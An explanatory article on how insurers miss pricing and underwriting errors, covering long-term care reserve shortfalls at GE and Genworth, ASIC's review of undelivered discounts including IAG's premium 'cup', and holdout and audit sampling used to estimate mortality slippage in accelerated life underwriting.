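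GE later strengthened its checks. GE (2019) described a formal challenge process with outside actuaries, internal auditors and an external audit. But GE still depended on timely reports from more than 200 insurers, and small changes in its assumptions could change reserves by large amounts. Cutting the assumed yearly improvement in health from 1.6% to 1.25%, along with a related change, added $1.2 billion to reserves. In the same review, a more optimistic assumption about investment returns reduced them by $1.9 billion. GE defended the new 1.25% partly by noting that it was within the range its competitors used.

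### What Genworth's customers now pay

Genworth, a large insurer that GE once owned, has made its corrections mainly by raising premiums and persuading customers to accept smaller benefits. Genworth (2025) reported to Maine's regulator the cumulative premium increases that states had approved between 2007 and January 2025.

| Genworth product | Years sold in Maine | Average increase, nationwide | Average increase, Maine |
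|---|---|---|---|
| PCS I | 1995–2004 | 656% | 130% |
| PCS II | 1998–2003 | 587% | 154% |
| Choice I | 2001–2004 | 331% | 143% |
| Choice II | 2003–2011 | 215% | 135% |
| Flex I | 2011–2013 | 81% | 49% |

Someone who began by paying $1,000 a year for PCS I would now pay $7,560 at the national average, or $2,300 at Maine's. Newer products have had smaller increases, probably because Genworth priced them better, but it has also had less time to raise their premiums.

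When one state refuses an increase, the insurer must absorb the loss or recover it elsewhere, so Maine's lower figures don't mean that care is cheaper there. Leavitt concluded that Penn Treaty's customers in South Dakota were subsidizing those in Pennsylvania. In 2025 the Maine Bureau of Insurance reduced many of Genworth's latest requests, which were as high as 233%, and required the company to phase in any increase above 25%. Maryland made a deeper cut in January 2026. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Long-Term Care Approved Rates for 2026* (2026) shows that Continental Casualty requested 212.3% on some lifetime policies and received 32.25% over two years.

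Genworth is still making up the shortfall. Its approved premium increases averaged 38% in 2025, but the segment that contains its old long-term care, life and annuity policies lost $317 million, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Genworth Financial taking the offensive after years of LTCi rate struggles*. The company values the premium increases and benefit cuts it has achieved since 2012 at about $34.5 billion, which is roughly how much of the shortfall it has covered so far, mostly with its customers' money.

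An insurer that prices new policies on 1% lapses is much less exposed to the original mistake, because lapses cannot fall below zero. In the earlier example, if nobody lapsed, the break-even premium would rise from $2,250 to $2,500, or 11%. Long claims and poor investment returns could still do more damage.

### Was the assumption reasonable?

The industry's defense is that nobody could have known its pricing assumptions would prove wrong. Jesse Slome, who heads a trade association for long-term care insurance, argues in InsuranceNewsNet's *Birth of LTCi* that the products were never priced incorrectly and that the assumptions, though wrong, were reasonable. Slome has an interest in this view, but Leavitt, who had none, also found that Penn Treaty's old policies were reasonably priced given the information available when it sold them.

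This is fairly convincing for the first policies. An actuary in the 1980s had little experience of how long people would keep this kind of cover and could hardly have foreseen the spread of assisted living. It is less convincing for policies that insurers sold once they had several years of their own lapse data. It doesn't excuse the managers of GE's subsidiary, because they became more optimistic as the evidence got worse.

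A reasonable best guess can also be a poor basis for a price. If an actuary thinks a rate of 5% is likely but can't rule out 1%, the sensitivity tests that validators routinely run would show that the lower rate requires a premium about 60% higher. The insurer can then charge more, sell fewer policies until it knows more, or take the risk knowingly. Charging more would have been difficult while competitors charged less on the same assumption.

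### Would more reviewers have helped?

More reviewers of the same kind would probably have made little difference. Many qualified actuaries worked on Penn Treaty's case, and the main two still disagreed by at least $1.2 billion. A third would have added another opinion about how policyholders would behave in their nineties. At GE, an actuary and internal auditors raised doubts, but they needed someone to act on them. Penn Treaty's regulators rejected many justified requests for premium increases.

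GE's 2017 review team rebuilt the claims forecasts from the data instead of adjusting the old ones, and found a shortfall that years of annual tests had missed. Some of the data were new, so an earlier rebuild would have found less, but it might have found enough to stop the subsidiary from becoming more optimistic in 2015.

Insurers could also have decided before the first sale what evidence would make them change the price. For example, an insurer that expected 5% lapses could have committed to stop selling at the current price if fewer than 3% of customers lapsed in each of the first three years. One person with access to the policy records could check that. In the earlier example, the insurer would then have needed to raise existing customers' premiums by about 70%, compared with 260% after 15 years, and would have sold no more policies at the wrong price.

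## Discounts that Australian insurers promised and did not apply

Australian car and home insurers promised customers discounts, such as for loyalty or making no claims, but their pricing systems then removed part of the discount. Some of these failures lasted more than ten years, although the insurers' own staff could have found them in days by recalculating some customers' premiums and comparing them with the advertised terms. Long-term care insurers, by contrast, had to wait decades for proof that their prices were wrong.

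### The review that ASIC ordered

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services, had repeatedly warned insurers about failing to apply promised discounts. ASIC's *When the price is not right* (2023) lists a public announcement in 2013 about discounts that the insurer Suncorp had failed to give, a 2015 report on minimum premiums that could undermine no-claims discounts, and a reminder in 2017. Insurers kept reporting breaches, and in October 2021 ASIC called on all general insurers, which sell car, home and similar cover, to check whether customers had received the promised discounts.

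It also wrote to 11 insurers that together held 68% of the market. They had to review five years of promises, correct the faults, repay customers and report back. A senior executive at each insurer had to confirm in writing that the review was satisfactory. The insurers expected to repay about A$815 million to more than 5.6 million customers.

| Insurer | Expected repayment (A$) | Policies | Average per policy (A$) |
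|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance Australia Group (IAG), two companies | 447.2 million | 4,254,000 | 105 |
| RACQ | 222.0 million | 759,000 | 292 |
| QBE | 90.4 million | 746,000 | 121 |
| AAI (Suncorp's brands) | 19.6 million | 165,000 | 119 |
| Six others | 36.4 million | 614,000 | 59 |
| Total | 815.6 million | 6,538,000 | 125 |

(The repayments include interest and taxes, and one policy may have been overcharged for several years. They also cover every failure reported since January 2018, so insurers had found some of them before the review.)

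The true total may be higher because many of the insurers checked only a sample of their promises. In all, the insurers tested 2,000 promises on about 500 products.

### How a price floor cancels a discount

Nearly half of the money, more than $379 million, was for discounts that price floors had reduced. A price floor is the lowest premium the system will charge. In ASIC's example, a customer's premium is $100, the advertised discount is 10% and the floor is $95. If the system applies the discount first, the price falls to $90 and the floor then raises it to $95, so the customer receives half of the promised discount. If the system applies the floor first, the $100 premium is already above it, and the discount then brings the price down to $90. Six of the 11 insurers found that floors had reduced their discounts.

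IAG, Australia's largest general insurer, used a version that was harder to see. The company applied what it called a "cup", which limited how far a customer's premium could fall from one year to the next. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited*, Justice Abraham (2023) described how the cup worked on policies that an IAG subsidiary sold under the NRMA brand between March 2014 and September 2019.

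Suppose a customer paid $700 last year and the cup limits any fall in price to 10%. This year the base premium, which is the price before discounts, is $740, and the customer qualifies for 20% off. The system subtracts the discount and gets $592. That is about 15% less than last year, so the cup lifts the price to $630. The system then raises the base premium to $787.50, so that taking 20% off gives $630.

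| | Without the cup | With the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Base premium | $740.00 | $787.50 |
| 20% discount | −$148.00 | −$157.50 |
| Premium charged | $592.00 | $630.00 |

The customer pays $38 too much, but the renewal certificate shows a discount of exactly 20%, which is larger in dollars than the correct discount. Some later premiums were also too high because IAG calculated them partly from the previous year's inflated base premium.

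### Why complaints did not expose it

By Abraham's figures, cupping raised premiums about 1,785,000 times and cost customers $60.2 million before taxes. That is about $34 each time, or 5% of what they paid. Few people would spend an hour on the phone over $34, and these customers did not know they had lost it. The arithmetic on the certificate was correct, so checking it would not have revealed the loss. The first time cupping affected a customer, their bill had also just fallen by the largest amount IAG allowed, so they had little reason to complain.

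Eight of the 11 insurers in the review found that even employees or associates had not received discounts they were probably entitled to. ASIC concluded that complaints can't replace an insurer's own checks, because customers can't see which discount the system applied or what they were owed.

The losses were much easier to see in total. At $34 each, fewer than 30,000 overcharges add up to $1 million. But someone has to add up the differences between the promised and actual prices, because ordinary accounts record the overcharges as premium income.

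### An accurate model with a broken promise

The usual validation tests would probably have missed the cup. Back-testing would have found nothing wrong if the model behind the $740 base premium predicted claims accurately. If the documentation included the cup, rebuilding the calculation from it would also have given $630. The code did what its designers intended, so to find the fault a validator had to read the brochure as well as the technical specification.

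The cup might not even have reached a validator, since a strict definition of a model leaves out rules that estimate nothing.

Other failures were ordinary bugs. One insurer's system sometimes applied the wrong no-claims discount if, shortly before a policy renewal, the insurer changed its view of who had caused an accident. Staff corrected the price by hand when a customer asked about it.

ASIC blamed much of the problem on poor communication between departments. Some insurers had no central list of the promises they had made. At one insurer, lawyers were supposed to approve all marketing material that contained a pricing promise, but nobody had clearly documented this rule, so business teams consulted them only when they already saw a problem. Some policy documents described discounts that the insurer had never intended to give, and repeated reviews over many years did not correct these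 errors.

IAG was introducing new discounts that would cut some premiums sharply, and it designed the cup partly to protect its revenue. According to Abraham, the team that developed the cup understood its effect on discounts, and other staff raised concerns. Some realized that customers would not notice because "the numbers would add up". IAG had several opportunities to remove the cup between 2014 and 2016. None of the committees that first approved it directly considered whether customers could see its effect, and nobody told the board.

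The subsidiary admitted breaking the law and agreed to a $40 million penalty. It argued that it had paired the cup with a cap on increases to protect customers from sudden price changes. It also argued that nobody had called the premiums excessive and that its mistake was failing to disclose how it calculated them. ASIC replied that the cap could not have helped a customer in a year when the cup applied, and that both protected IAG's revenue. Abraham accepted that IAG had not intended to mislead anyone, but found that the senior staff involved ought to have known what was happening.

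The argument about disclosure has some merit, since the same premiums might have been lawful if IAG had explained the cup clearly. It also means that a change to a brochure can make an acceptable formula misleading, even if nobody changes the code.

### The loyalty case against IAG

A second case against IAG concerns a model that predicts customers' behavior. ASIC (2023) sued two IAG subsidiaries over home insurance sold under the SGIO, SGIC and RACV brands, which together renewed more than a million policies between 2017 and 2022. The insurers promised these customers discounts for staying with the brand or, in some cases, for holding several policies.

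ASIC's *Second Further Amended Concise Statement* (2025) describes how the companies set renewal prices. A "demand model" predicted how likely each customer was to renew at different premiums. The companies then gave smaller percentage increases to customers who seemed likely to leave if the price rose, and larger ones to those who seemed likely to stay. They subtracted the loyalty discount only after that. ASIC alleges that the model's inputs included how long customers had been with the brand, and that longer-standing customers tended to, or may have tended to, get larger increases. It also alleges that the companies did not know whether, or by how much, these inputs affected any individual's premium.

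ASIC's 2023 report has a simple example of the general problem, which it calls a "loyalty tax". An insurer gives a customer 15% off for loyalty but sets the starting price 20% above what a new customer with the same risk would pay:

**1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02**

The loyal customer pays 2% more than the new one. A more accurate demand model would not solve this, because if loyal customers really are less likely to leave, the model would identify them more reliably and the insurer would raise their prices with more confidence.

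IAG denies that it misled customers and says it delivered its loyalty offers, according to The Nightly's *NRMA Insurance parent Insurance Australia Group sued over 'loyalty tax' on policies*. The dispute is largely about what the companies implied by offering a loyalty discount. They did subtract the discount from the initial premium, but ASIC argues they also implied that they would not use a customer's loyalty to raise that premium. ASIC's interpretation seems closer to what most customers would expect, but its case is harder to prove than the cupping case, where IAG admitted the breach. The hearing on liability ended on May 1, 2026, and Justice Anderson reserved judgment. Customers have also brought a class action in the Supreme Court of Victoria, and their claim adds home policies sold under the NRMA brand.

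ASIC has pursued other insurers too. RACQ admitted misleading customers about discounts on certain types of cover and agreed that the penalty ASIC sought was appropriate (ASIC, 2025). ASIC then sued RACQ again over price comparisons in renewal notices (ASIC, 2025). ASIC (2024) alleged that QBE's pricing model may have reduced discounts for over half a million customers, in some cases to nothing. ASIC (2026) sued Auto & General over discounts advertised for its Budget Direct policies.

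### Recalculating a few premiums

To test the NRMA discount, an employee could have priced the same renewal with and without it. In the earlier example, the system would have returned $630 and $740, a discount of 15% when the customer was promised 20%. Checking the certificate alone would not have revealed the shortfall, because its base premium was already inflated.

The cup changed nothing for customers whose premiums were stable, so the tester would have needed to include some whose premiums were about to fall sharply. A small random sample might have included few such customers. But the cup was a fixed rule, so one well-chosen case would have been enough to show that it reduced the discount. The loyalty model needs a broader test, such as comparing the average percentage increase for customers who have been with the insurer for one year with that for customers who have been there for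 15.

A small team could do this work. If testing one promise takes two working days, the 2,000 promises in the review would take 4,000 days, or about 18 people working for a year. That is fewer than two people per insurer. (The two days are an assumption, and a realistic one only if the insurer has a list of its promises and a tool for recalculating premiums.)

The test is much harder to do years later. One insurer in ASIC's review could reproduce the premium charged for only 60% of the home policies in its sample. Another had records of 13.5 million manual price overrides, about 12.5 million of them with no reason given. Some insurers add a random element to their prices to stop other companies from harvesting their online quotes, which also makes the prices harder to recalculate. Insurers had no central lists of their promises, so they had to search old advertisements and policy documents.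 The review covered more than 300,000 documents.

IAG's pricing team already knew what the test would have shown, so the test would have helped only if the result had gone to someone who was responsible for the promise and could have the cup removed.

### What brought the failures to light

An outside firm eventually alerted IAG to the problem. Justice Rofe (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited*, recounts a May 2019 meeting with Deloitte, which was helping IAG compensate customers who had bought its policies through the health insurer HBF. Deloitte pointed out possible problems with discounts and suggested that they might extend beyond those customers. According to Abraham, Deloitte had already come across a problem with cupping at another insurer. IAG investigated, reported the cup to ASIC in September 2019, and removed it later that month.

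IAG then set up a taskforce to compare its promises with its pricing processes. Up to 300 people worked on it at a time, including outside consultants and a team that dealt with customers. In June 2022 IAG put the cost of running the program at $115 million and expected to refund $380 million on about 4 million policies, which works out to about $29 in running costs and $95 in refunds per policy.

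ASIC found that even after some insurers publicly announced large repayments, their competitors had not checked whether they had the same problem. In a few cases, insurers had noticed likely failures earlier and decided to do little or nothing about them. Many investigated thoroughly only after ASIC told them to in 2021 and made a named executive accountable for the result.

Even then, the speed of detection varied widely. Over the next 18 months or so, the insurers reported 423 suspected failures with dates showing how long detection took. The median was 52 days, but 63 took a year or more to find, and 35 of all those reported had lasted over five years. The median is a poor measure of the harm, because it counts a fault that affected ten customers for a week the same as one that affected a million for five years. Another 181 reports lacked those dates, and some of those faults may have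 been among the oldest.

One insurer avoided part of the problem by never offering a discount for holding both home and car insurance, which it knew its systems could not reliably apply.

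## Life insurance without a medical exam and the checking of random samples

Many US life insurers now let an algorithm approve healthy-looking applicants without a medical exam. An insurer can check a discount by recalculating the premium, but it cannot check these approvals that way because it cannot calculate when an applicant will die. To find out how often the algorithm is wrong, insurers pick some of these applicants at random, collect more medical evidence about them, and ask an underwriter to decide again. This takes weeks, while waiting for enough deaths to judge the algorithm would take many years.

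### How accelerated underwriting works

In full underwriting, an examiner measures the applicant's height, weight and blood pressure and takes blood and urine samples. A laboratory tests the samples, including for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. An underwriter then uses the results to assign a risk class. According to *Accelerated Underwriting* (2024), a survey by the reinsurer PartnerRe, full underwriting took 28 days on average and accelerated underwriting took 8.

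In accelerated underwriting, applicants whom an algorithm rates as low-risk skip the medical exam and fluid tests. The applicant answers health questions, and the insurer looks up prescriptions, driving offenses and earlier insurance applications in outside databases. The algorithm then clears the applicant or sends them to full underwriting. The *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report* (Klein and Li, 2023), written for the Society of Actuaries, covers 24 insurers. The most common limits were ages 18 to 60 and cover of $100,000 to $1 million. About half the insurers used a single algorithm both to waive the tests and to choose the risk class.

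Accelerated underwriting is not always automated. Swiss Re's *Accelerated Underwriting in Focus* separates accelerating a case, which means waiving the tests, from automating it, which means letting software decide. At a few of the companies in Klein and Li's survey, an underwriter still looked at every accelerated case. The error rates below therefore measure what insurers miss when they skip the tests, including some misses in cases that an underwriter had looked at.

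Estimates of how many applicants skip the tests vary a lot. Gen Re (2025) found that an average of 59% of applications qualified at 30 insurers, while PartnerRe's average was 25%. Much of the gap may come from differences in the denominator. *Accelerated Underwriting* (Pickett and Holt, 2019) points out that some insurers divide by all applicants within the age and amount limits, while others divide only by those who have already passed some screening questions.

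### Holdouts and audits

In a random holdout, the insurer randomly selects some of the applicants whom the algorithm would approve and asks them for the exam and fluid tests before making an offer. An underwriter assigns each applicant a class from the full evidence, and the insurer records it next to the class that the algorithm would have offered. The applicant gets the underwriter's class, so the insurer corrects any error in that case as well as measuring the algorithm.

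In a post-issue audit, the insurer orders the customer's medical records after selling the policy, usually a statement from their doctor, and an underwriter works out which class the customer should have had. If the records show that the customer hid something important, the insurer may rescind the policy, or cancel it as if it had never existed. Of the 15 insurers in Klein and Li's survey that did audits, five said they always rescinded when they found a customer they should have declined, and the other ten sometimes did.

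If an insurer draws its holdouts from all applicants, the sample includes people whom the algorithm would have sent for tests anyway. Drawing only from those the algorithm would accept shows the errors that would have got through. Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting and mortality slippage in the Canadian life insurance market* recommends choosing the holdouts at the start but still running each one through every rule and model, which gives the insurer results for both groups. Some Canadian insurers send holdouts straight to full underwriting and never record what the algorithm would have decided, so they can't compare its decisions with the underwriters'.

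Insurers also audit policies that look suspicious, such as those sold by an agent whose customers never admit to smoking. These targeted audits find more errors per case, but an insurer that mixed them into the random sample would overestimate its error rate.

### Turning disagreements into expected deaths

Counting disagreements gives a slightly wrong class the same weight as a missed cancer. Actuaries therefore convert the results into mortality slippage, the extra death claims they expect from people the algorithm put in the wrong class.

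The table shows 300 invented cases, with the algorithm's class in the columns and the underwriter's in the rows. Relative mortality is a group's death rate compared with that of ordinary policyholders. *Confusing the Matrix* (Holt, 2022) gives the figures for the top three classes, and *Confusing the Matrix Part II* (Holt, 2023) gives those for tobacco users and declined applicants.

| Underwriter's class | Algorithm: best | Algorithm: preferred | Algorithm: standard | Total | Relative mortality |
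|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100 | 5 | 0 | 105 | 80% |
| Preferred | 12 | 77 | 10 | 99 | 100% |
| Standard | 5 | 14 | 66 | 85 | 120% |
| Tobacco user | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 250% |
| Decline | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 500% |
| Total | 120 | 100 | 80 | 300 | |

The underwriter agrees with the algorithm in 243 cases, or 81%. To get the slippage, the actuary adds up the relative mortality of all 300 people twice, once with each set of classes:

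**Algorithm: 120 × 0.8 + 100 × 1.0 + 80 × 1.2 = 292**

**Underwriter: 105 × 0.8 + 99 × 1.0 + 85 × 1.2 + 6 × 2.5 + 5 × 5.0 = 325**

**Slippage: 325 ÷ 292 − 1 = 11.3%**

Of the 57 disagreements, 46 are between the top three classes, and these 46 add only 1.4 percentage points in total. The six hidden tobacco users add 3.1 points. The five people whom the insurer should have declined add 6.8 points, more than the other 52 combined.

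The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed mortality of 500%. Slippage would be 7.9% at 300% and 14.7% at 700%. Insurers have little experience of their own to base the assumption on, because they did not insure the people they declined. PartnerRe compared laboratory and exam results with later deaths and found mortality of about 500% among applicants with a body mass index of 50 or more. This supports the usual 500% for one reason to decline, but mortality may be much higher or lower for other reasons.

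### What 33,000 checked cases showed

By the end of 2023, the reinsurer Munich Re had collected holdout and audit results from its clients on over 33,000 people in 30 programs, covering 11 years. Seeman and Herzog (2024), in *Accelerated Underwriting*, report that the reviewer chose the same class as the accelerated process in 81% of cases. Estimated slippage was 12% from holdouts and 15% from audits. The data included more than 1,400 confirmed tobacco users, 40% of whom had not disclosed their tobacco use.

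Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting* reports agreement rates of 86% for audits and 77% for holdouts, yet audits showed more slippage. The invented figures below show how this can happen. They assume the algorithm expected 100% relative mortality for everyone.

| Result of the review | Change in expected deaths | Holdouts | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
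| Same class | 0 | 231 | 258 |
| One class better | −20% | 18 | 2 |
| One class worse | +20% | 39 | 27 |
| Undisclosed tobacco use | +150% | 7 | 5 |
| Should have been declined | +400% | 5 | 8 |
| Cases reviewed | | 300 | 300 |
| **Agreement** | | **77%** | **86%** |
| **Slippage** | | **12%** | **15%** |

The audits find 27 fewer disagreements, but three more people whom the insurer should have declined, and those three outweigh all the rest.

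Holdouts and audits are good at finding different things. An insurance laboratory measures cholesterol and cotinine, so holdouts turn up many small differences and more smokers. Doctors do not routinely test for cotinine and may not know that a patient smokes. But medical records can show a history of drug abuse or heart disease that a blood sample would miss. Compared with audits, holdouts also found nine times as many people who deserved a better class than the algorithm gave them. People who get a poor offer often buy elsewhere, so few of them are left for an audit to find. Holdouts can miss applicants with something serious to hide, because they can drop out when the insurer asks for a blood test.

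Swiss Re's study of more than 37,000 checked policies also found slippage of about 15%. Of every 100 accelerated policies, 1.8 should have been declined or postponed, and these caused 40% of the slippage. Programs that let more than half of eligible applicants skip the tests had twice the slippage of those that let fewer than 40% skip them.

Klein and Li found the opposite pattern. For 2022, slippage averaged 17% in holdouts at 15 companies and 9% in audits at six. Agreement was again higher in audits, at 86% against 71%, but the audits found fewer people to decline. The six companies may have had better programs, and Klein and Li used their own rough mortality factors. It is probably safer to conclude that the two methods measure different things than that one always gives the higher figure.

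Holdout slippage varied much more among the individual companies in their survey, from −4% to 70%. A negative figure means the algorithm was, on balance, too strict. Some of this range must reflect real differences between programs, and some is probably chance.

### How much slippage is acceptable

Skipping tests will always let some errors through, so an insurer has to decide how many to accept. Hu and Kocisak (2026), two researchers at RGA, another reinsurer, argue in *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting* that the number depends on why the insurer skips the tests. When the aim is to sell more policies, they compare slippage to the cost of a sales promotion. The insurer accepts, say, 10% more deaths than under full underwriting because a quicker process attracts more customers. A percentage is suitable here because bigger policies bring in bigger premiums as well as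 bigger losses. But the business must remain profitable after the slippage, or extra sales will only add to the losses.

If the insurer only wants to save money on tests, Hu and Kocisak recommend measuring slippage in dollars. Their example is a 35-year-old man who wants $250,000 of cover for 20 years. The algorithm puts him in the best class, while full underwriting would have put him in the standard class. This mistake costs the insurer $69 in today's money.

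If skipping the tests saves $150 per applicant, the insurer would save money overall even if it made this mistake with every 35-year-old. PartnerRe's *The Volatility Effect of Declinable Labs in Small Sample Sizes* gets a very different result when it simulates 1,000 men aged 50 with an average of $1 million in cover. Applicants whose laboratory results should have led to a decline cost the insurer a median of $261,750 in total, or about $262 for every policy sold. That is more than the $150 saved, so this insurer should pay for the tests.

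Both measures reflect the insurer's interests. When the algorithm puts a healthy person in too expensive a class, slippage falls because the insurer collects more premium than it needs. In Klein and Li's survey, an average of 8% of holdouts for 2022 deserved a better class than the accelerated process gave them. An insurer could meet its slippage target partly by overcharging about one customer in 12. To protect customers as well, it would have to count the errors in each direction separately.

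### How many cases are enough

Klein and Li found that insurers held out an average of 4% of eligible applications in 2022 and audited 6%. Six of 21 companies held out none, and seven of 19 audited none. The highest shares that year were 11% for holdouts and 25% for audits. Swiss Re gives 10% as the usual share for random checks.

These percentages say little about how much an insurer can learn. If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* cases is wrong, the 95% margin of error is approximately

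**1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

With an error rate of 19%, the margin of error is 4.4 percentage points for a sample of 300 cases and 1.4 points for 3,000. The formula doesn't include the total number of decisions, which matters only when the sample is a large part of that total. A correction then makes the margin smaller. For 300 cases, the margin rounds to 4.4 points whether the insurer made 10,000 decisions or a million.

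Checking a fixed percentage of cases therefore gives small insurers too few to estimate an overall error rate and large ones more than they need. The companies in Klein and Li's survey expected to sell between 350 and 420,000 accelerated policies in 2022. Checking 4% would mean 14 cases at the smallest and 16,800 at the largest. With 14 cases, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so the insurer could hardly tell a good algorithm from a terrible one. Munich Re's *Random holdouts* advises insurers to aim for a set number of cases instead, from several hundred to 1,000 a year.

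This makes the work manageable for a small team. Assuming a review takes an hour, one underwriter working six hours a day on nothing else could do 1,000 reviews in about 167 working days, whether the company sells 20,000 policies a year or 400,000. The medical tests cost extra. The team has to grow when the insurer wants separate error rates for different groups. To measure the error rate in each of ten sales channels to within 4.4 points, the insurer would need 300 cases from each, or 3,000 in all.

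Slippage is harder to measure than the error rate because so much of it comes from a few people. The margins for slippage below come from the 300 invented cases in the first table.

| Cases checked | Margin for a 19% error rate | Margin for 11% slippage | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 error at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | ±4.4 points | ±6.4 points | 26% |
| 1,000 | ±2.4 points | ±3.5 points | 63% |
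| 3,000 | ±1.4 points | ±2.0 points | 95% |

After 300 cases, the insurer knows only that its slippage is probably between 5% and 18%. Holt and Shubert (2024), in *Confusing the Matrix*, reach a similar result with their own invented data. They estimate slippage at 10.9% and ask whether an insurer that allowed for 8% in its prices has a problem. With 300 cases the insurer can't tell, but with 3,000 it can be fairly sure there is a problem.

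The last column uses a different formula. If an error affects a share *p* of decisions, the chance that a sample of *n* cases contains at least one is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If an error occurs in one decision out of 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 cases has a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one instance of it. As a rule of thumb, if an error occurs once in every N decisions, the insurer needs to check 3N cases to have that chance of finding it. An insurer that sells 36,000 accelerated policies a year will make this one-in-1,000 error with about 36 customers a year.

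### When the worst errors are missing from the sample

The smallest program in Munich Re's data had 74 checked cases. If 1.8% of policies should have been declined, as Swiss Re found, a sample of 74 has a 26% chance of containing none of them. In the first table, slippage would fall from 11.3% to 4.5% if the five declines had been correct decisions. An insurer whose sample missed such cases could therefore believe that its slippage was less than half the true rate.

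Actuaries often estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, in which a computer draws thousands of new samples from the cases they already have. Holt and Shubert warn that this doesn't help when the original sample contains no declines, because the new samples won't contain any either. One remedy they suggest is to add the number of declines the insurer would expect from industry studies. This is sensible, though part of the result is then assumed rather than measured from the insurer's own program.

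PartnerRe's simulation shows how much chance still affects the results from a sample of 1,000. It assumes that the insurer's other data catch a typical share of the dangerous laboratory results. In the median simulation, 9 people with such results got through, and in the middle 80% of simulations, between 5 and 13 did. The insurer had aimed for a 5% profit margin and was left with between 4% and 1%. Two companies with identical programs could easily reach different conclusions about whether to continue.

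### Applicants who withdraw or answer differently

A random sample can stop being random before the results arrive, because some applicants withdraw after they are selected. According to Seeman and Herzog, about 10% of applicants selected as holdouts withdraw, and Swiss Re has seen rates well over 30%.

Suppose an insurer randomly selects 1,000 applicants for checking, 18 of whom it should decline. If 100 applicants withdraw, including 9 of those 18, the insurer will find 9 declines in the remaining 900 cases, or 1.0%, when the true rate is 1.8%. The applicants it did not select had no reason to withdraw, so the 1.8% of them it should have declined now have policies.

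Some people withdraw for innocent reasons, such as disliking needles or finding a cheaper policy. In Klein and Li's survey, 15% of applicants withdrew even from full underwriting. Pickett and Holt suggest giving withdrawals their own row in the table and comparing them with the number the insurer expected. If twice as many people as usual withdraw from the best class, the insurer should suspect that some of them knew what the test would find.

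Audits avoid this problem because the customer doesn't have to do anything. But the insurer may not receive every record it requests, and people who rarely see a doctor have little in their records.

The possibility of a test also changes what people write on the application. In accelerated underwriting, the "sentinel effect" usually means that applicants answer more truthfully if they think the insurer might test them. But Bergstrom (1998), in *The Value of the Sentinel Effect*, used the term for unhealthy people who choose an amount of cover small enough to avoid a test.

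Smokers have a good reason to lie, since they typically pay two to four times as much as other customers. *Demographic Predictors of False Negative Self-Reported Tobacco Use Status in an Insurance* (Palmier, Lanzrath and colleagues, 2014) covers 6.2 million applicants who took a urine test between 1999 and 2012. Of those who tested positive for cotinine, 19.3% had denied using tobacco, although most of them probably knew the insurer would check. The 40% in Munich Re's accelerated programs is about twice that rate.

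The comparison suggests that people lie more when they expect no test, but it is rough because the two groups applied in different years and to different companies. Palmier and colleagues also left out people who admitted using tobacco but tested negative. Counting them as users would reduce the 19.3% to about 10% and widen the gap.

The sentinel effect makes holdouts useful beyond the cases they check, but it also makes slippage harder to measure. An insurer that measures 12% slippage has measured it among people who knew they might have to give a blood sample. If it then abolished holdouts because 12% was acceptable, more applicants might lie and the figure would no longer apply. Applicants whom the algorithm doesn't clear also have to take the tests, which deters lying too, but this deterrent weakens as insurers let more people skip them.

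### An imperfect standard and very few deaths

All these calculations treat the reviewer's decision as correct, but underwriters sometimes disagree about the same file. In an audit, the underwriter also has to guess what an exam would have shown. Holt hopes the resulting errors roughly cancel out, but thinks they are less likely to if the underwriter only looks for lies instead of reassessing the whole case.

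A new method may also be right where full underwriting is wrong. *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates* (Hu and Pickett, 2026) shows how much this matters when an algorithm can decline people by itself. Suppose that both methods accept the same 960 applicants, but the algorithm also accepts 20 whom an underwriter would decline and declines 20 whom an underwriter would accept. Assume that declined applicants have five times the normal mortality.

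The same decisions can give different slippage figures, depending on the health of the 20 people whom only the algorithm declined. If they are as healthy as other accepted applicants, slippage is about 8%. If they also have five times the normal mortality, because the algorithm correctly detected a danger that underwriters overlook, slippage is zero. The problem is smaller in most accelerated programs, where an applicant who fails the algorithm's checks goes to full underwriting.

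Insurers can settle such questions only by counting deaths, and there have been very few. Most programs started in 2017 or later, and their customers are mainly young and healthy. One insurer told Klein and Li that it had seen 14 deaths, and another had seen eight in three years. To distinguish 12% slippage from chance, an insurer would need about 270 deaths. If one customer in 1,000 dies each year, that would take 270,000 policies for a year, or 27,000 for ten years. Swiss Re says that some insurers still struggle to identify accelerated policies in their claims systems.

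Holdouts and audits therefore produce forecasts of slippage, but these rest on better evidence than the long-term care insurers had. A laboratory test can identify an undisclosed smoker today. It is uncertain how much earlier such people will die, but insurers have studied that for a long time.

### Checking many cases first and fewer later

Seeman and Herzog advise insurers to start by checking a high share of cases, sometimes all of them, and to reduce the share once they are comfortable with the results. This fits the sampling mathematics, since a smaller share of a larger number of policies can yield as many results. An insurer that checks all 1,000 policies it sells in its pilot year has 1,000 results. If it later sells 20,000 a year, it can check 5% and still have 1,000.

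Some insurers have reduced their checking. The highest holdout share in Klein and Li's survey fell from 55% in 2020 to 11% in 2022. The average halved from 8% in 2019 to 4%, mostly because one company made a large cut. Insurers did not always check less because they were more confident. One stopped its holdouts during the COVID-19 pandemic and resumed them in spring 2022.

Reducing the checks is risky if the program keeps changing. Twenty-two of the 24 companies changed their programs between 2020 and 2022, most often by adjusting the maximum or minimum amount of cover. Both Munich Re and Swiss Re found that slippage had risen over time, even though insurers had more data and experience. Swiss Re attributes the rise to insurers letting more applicants skip the tests to keep up with competitors, and to customers and agents learning that a test was unlikely.

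Old results can hide such a change. Suppose slippage is 10% for three years and 18% in the fourth, with equal samples each year. The four-year average is 12%, which looks like a slight deterioration. Holt and Shubert recommend analyzing the results separately after a new model, a major rule change or a new sales partner, even though each sample is then smaller. An insurer could also return to checking most cases after each of these changes until it has several hundred new results.

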